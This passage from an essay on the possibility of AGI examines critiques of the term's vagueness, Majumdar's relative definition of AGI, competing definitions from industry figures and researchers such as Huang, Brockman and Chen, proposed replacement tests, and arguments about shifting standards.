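Some experts who answered "never" in surveys probably had arguments like these in mind. Lucas wrote that a machine could simulate any piece of mind-like behaviour but not every piece. The 2006 Dartmouth survey asked about simulating every aspect of human intelligence, so anyone Lucas had convinced should have answered "never". The same person could have given Müller and Bostrom a date for HLMI, which is a less demanding standard. Someone convinced by Searle could have given a date in both surveys if they took "simulate" to refer to behaviour.

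The only direct evidence of why experts answer "never" comes from the few respondents who gave reasons, such as those in Zeng and Sun's survey who mentioned consciousness or emotions. Even Bishop, who has long argued against machine consciousness, defended "never" in Müller and Bostrom's survey by saying that a machine without understanding couldn't do the work. That claim goes further than the Chinese room argument, which imagines a system that answers perfectly without understanding anything.

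Survey respondents who answered "never" weren't asked whether consciousness was their reason, so we can't tell how common that reason was. Anyone who answered "never" for HLMI only because they believe machines will never feel anything was answering a different question from the one in the survey.

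## Is AGI too vague an idea ever to be achieved?

Anyone who argues that AGI is impossible has to define it. Some critics think that nobody has, and that AGI will not arrive because the term has no definite meaning. In 2026, the same vagueness made it easy for other people to announce that AGI was already here.

### "Feel the AGI!"

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender are among the best-known critics of the term "AGI". In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they make two claims. The first is that the term has no precise meaning and refers to no particular technology that is about to appear. They point out that Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta says it is building AGI, admitted to having no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it.

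They also claim that companies choose definitions that suit their finances, and that promises of AGI serve as cover for abandoning the existing social contract. For example, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has said that we needn't worry about AI's carbon emissions because AGI will solve climate change.

Either claim could be true without the other. The $100 billion profit threshold that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on is the most openly financial definition Hanna and Bender mention, but it is also the most precise, since an accountant could check it. Biologists, by contrast, have argued for generations about what a species is, though no money depends on the answer.

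Companies can also have financial reasons to say that AGI has or hasn't been achieved. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that OpenAI's 2019 deal with Microsoft covered every model short of AGI. OpenAI therefore had a reason to declare AGI early, and Microsoft had a reason to resist. Fletcher and Khan add that Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 was already a form of AGI. These interests are a good reason to check each definition carefully, but they don't show whether a machine will ever meet it.

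Hanna and Bender do not say that AGI will never arrive, and their claim about the concept wouldn't prove that it won't. No exact sum of money makes a person rich, yet people do become rich. If "AGI" is vague in the same way, AGI could still arrive, but we couldn't name the exact day it did. People also define "AGI" differently, so there are several forecasts to make, and some of them may come true. Only a contradictory definition, like "the largest whole number", guarantees that nothing will ever fit it.

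### General at what?

Some popular definitions of AGI are impossible to meet. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives the example of a machine that can solve any problem. No program can do that, because some problems, such as determining for every program whether it will eventually stop, have no general method for solving them. If we leave those problems out, whether a machine counts as AGI depends entirely on which problems we keep.

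Defining AGI as a machine that can learn anything doesn't work either. Averaged over all possible patterns, every learning method does equally badly, so a method that is good at some patterns must be bad at others. The phrase "human-level" is coherent, but it doesn't specify which humans, which tasks or which tools.

Majumdar therefore defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, a weighting that says how often each task comes up, a way of scoring, and a budget of computing power, time and other resources. A system has to meet nine conditions, including adapting to new tasks, carrying skills over from old ones, and knowing how likely it is to succeed. The most basic condition is breadth:

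Pr[Π(*τ*, *A*; *B*) ≥ *θ*] ≥ 1 − *δ*

Here *τ* is a task drawn at random according to the weighting, Π is the score that system *A* gets on the task within budget *B*, *θ* is the pass mark, and *δ* is the share of failures allowed.

Suppose an AI assistant passes 98% of tasks whose results a computer can check, such as fixing a program, but only 60% of open-ended ones, such as planning a new product. Suppose also that the definition allows it to fail up to 10% of tasks. At a software firm where 90% of the work is checkable, the assistant passes 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2% of tasks, so it is broad enough. At a design firm where half the work is open-ended, the same assistant passes only 79%, which is too few. It falls short wherever open-ended tasks make up more than about 21% of the work.

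Majumdar concludes that, without these details, claims that AGI exists or is inevitable are undefined rather than false, and calls forecasts of its arrival date category errors. Majumdar states that the paper does not argue against progress in AI. The argument also doesn't support the view that AGI is impossible, because it implies that "AGI will never arrive" is as undefined as "AGI will arrive in 2030".

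The result also matters less than it first seems to. Majumdar proves that the verdict depends on the weighting by putting all the weight on one task that the system can do, and then all of it on one that it can't, but nobody would measure general intelligence in either way. A weighted average also can't be lower than its lowest score, so an assistant that passed at least 90% of every kind of task would be broad enough for any firm, however the firm weighted them. The weighting matters a great deal for today's uneven systems, but it would hardly matter for a machine without weak spots, which is roughly what many people mean by AGI.

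Majumdar also says that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can stop a system from counting as AGI, but the proof covers only changes larger than the share of failures allowed. In the example, tasks that the assistant always fails would have to make up about 4.5% of the software firm's work before the assistant dropped below 90%.

The paper also proves that no program can correctly determine, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. The theorem behind this applies to almost any question about what programs do, including whether they sort lists correctly, yet people use sorting programs every day. Once the tasks and their weighting are fixed, we can test a particular system. Testing the assistant on a random sample of 1,000 tasks would measure its pass rate at the software firm to within about 1.5 percentage points.

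### Huang's three standards

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has used at least two definitions of AGI. According to Diario UNO's *AGI*, he said in 2024 that if AGI meant passing almost any test designed for people, it might be about five years away. In March 2026 the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said, "I think we've achieved AGI", but noted that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. Later in the conversation, Kahn reports, he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero.

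On September 6, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang posted "AGI has arrived". In the same post, reproduced in ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026), he said that OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia hardware and that 400,000 more graphics processors were coming. He did not define AGI this time. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

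Greg Brockman gave a usable definition of AGI in the spring. R&D World reported that he told an interviewer AI would soon be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, though still unevenly, and that he was "70 to 80% there" on whether this had happened. Astra, released months later, still failed more than a quarter of the tasks on the computer-use test OSWorld 2.0, so it is doubtful that it meets even this standard.

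By September his claims were vaguer. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. According to Spyglass, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". In his reply to Huang, he wrote that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Such a claim is very hard to refute because it fits three different models and lets listeners supply the definition.

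Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", which is close to Hanna and Bender's view. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) quotes him and two Australian researchers. Toby Walsh, who ran the 2017 survey, said he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney said she did not believe Astra was AGI because there was no stable definition to judge it by. The lack of a definition would also prevent anyone from concluding that Astra isn't AGI.

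### The argument in *Nature*

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), four academics at the University of California San Diego, make the most careful case that AGI has arrived. Their comment *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* that February, defines general intelligence by breadth (ability in many areas) and depth (strong performance in each).

An article by the university's Erika Johnson lists what they don't require of a general intelligence. It doesn't have to be perfect, master every field or work the way a brain does, because no person is perfect or masters every field, and the brain is only one possible design. It doesn't need to move about either, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. They sort the evidence for general intelligence into three levels. The lowest is ordinary conversation, the next is expert work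 such as winning olympiad medals and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. They think LLMs have already reached the first two levels and that few humans reach the third.

This definition is reasonable, and it doesn't hold machines to a standard that most people would fail. Its weak point is the list of abilities. Chen and colleagues complain that industry leaders demand "instant learning", which is more than people can do. But people do learn gradually from experience and remember it for years, and LLMs were poor at this. If that ability belongs on the list, the LLMs of February 2026 were not yet general. The answer depends on which tasks count, which is Majumdar's problem again.

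In *AI and the human mind*, a published reply, Vannacci (2026) objects to judging people and LLMs by the same outward behaviour. Vannacci argues that we don't fully know how the mind works, but we do know that LLMs work by statistically predicting tokens. Because this explains what LLMs do, Vannacci sees no need to credit them with intelligence. Vannacci does not rule out AGI in principle, but says that showing it exists would require behaviour that a system's known mechanism can't fully explain.

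It is hard to see how any machine could meet that requirement. Engineers know the basic operating principles of whatever they build, and a machine's behaviour could go beyond its own mechanism only by something like a miracle. The requirement would also have the odd consequence that people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained the brain. So although Vannacci allows for AGI in principle, the standard comes close to ruling it out by definition.

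### Replacing the word with a test

A vague term can be made more precise. In 1950, Alan Turing thought "intelligent" was too poorly defined to be useful, so he proposed a game in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

Researchers have proposed many replacements for "AGI" since then. Kahn describes one that Google DeepMind published in March 2026. It divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as perception, memory, learning and social cognition, and compares AI with a representative sample of adults who have at least a secondary education. AGI would have to match the median adult in all ten. This avoids having to decide how much each faculty counts, though somebody still has to choose the ten and design tests for them. DeepMind thought existing tests were weakest for five of those faculties and offered $200,000 in prizes for better tests.

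Fletcher and Khan describe an economic test that Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers. An AI passes the test for a given job if it does the work and the employer decides to hire it without knowing it is an AI. Mann's milestone is passing the test for half of all jobs, weighted by money.

Once somebody chooses a test, "never" becomes a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. Anyone who said that no machine would ever pass for human in a text conversation has already been proved wrong, since judges in a 2025 experiment took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. To say "never" to DeepMind's standard, a sceptic has to believe that machines will always trail the median adult in at least one faculty, and should be able to say which one and why. For Mann's, the sceptic has to believe that more than half of all work, by value, will remain out of reach. Somebody could reasonably say "never"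 to DeepMind's standard and still give a date for Mann's.

People who think "AGI" is an empty word don't yet have an opinion on any of these predictions. The surveys on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave respondents a definition, so thinking "AGI" is empty was not a good reason to answer "never". LEAP's question also came with a definition, though the panel decides by vote whether a system meets it.

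A test can also turn out to measure the wrong thing. Kahn recalls that Eliza, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, convinced some people that it understood them, and that Eugene Goostman, another chatbot, officially passed a Turing test competition in 2014. Neither had most of the abilities that the Turing test was supposed to detect, so it made sense to ask for a harder test.

### A bar that rises with each success

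Musser writes that AI researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines after every advance, including the victories at chess and Go. If "AGI" means whatever machines can't do yet, it will never arrive. But that would be true even if machines did every job in the world, so we can't infer from it what they will be able to do.

Hardly anyone openly defines AGI that way, but critics usually complain that sceptics do so in practice. Chen and colleagues write that hypotheses which "retreat before each new success" amount to dogma rather than science. That is fair if sceptics change the standard only because a machine has met it. But people also learn from these successes. Many once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to play chess well, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't. They could then drop chess as a test without changing what they meant by general intelligence.

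One way to tell the two apart is to check whether the critics set their standard in advance. ARC Prize refused to call Astra AGI after Astra almost completed ARC-AGI-3, but it may not have moved the bar. Live Science quotes the foundation as saying that it had made its position clear when it launched the benchmark.

Marcus's case is more mixed. Forrester accuses him of switching from a definition of AGI he helped write with Hendrycks and colleagues to ten tasks from a bet, several of which look more like tests of superintelligence. But Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had published those tasks at the end of 2024, before that definition came out. According to the AGI Society, they had also said that success at eight of the ten would be strong evidence of generality. Using two standards at once is confusing, but he did not invent the harder one after Astra succeeded.

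The standard for AGI can also be lowered. Huang's was first passing nearly every human exam, then founding one briefly valuable company, and later he stated none. If people can keep lowering the standard until an existing system meets it, they can always claim that AGI is here, just as they can always claim it will never arrive if they keep raising the standard.

It also matters whether ordinary people could meet the new standard. A standard that required revolutionary discoveries would exclude almost everyone, and critics could keep raising it long after machines had overtaken most of us. Walsh's standard, the things an eight-year-old can do, has an upper limit. People could keep inventing new tests of this kind, but if machines passed each one at the first attempt, there would eventually be little reason to expect them to fail the next. Anyone who says that AGI will never arrive by this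 standard is predicting that people will always be able to find something easy for a child and too hard for any machine, which may be true but isn't true by definition.
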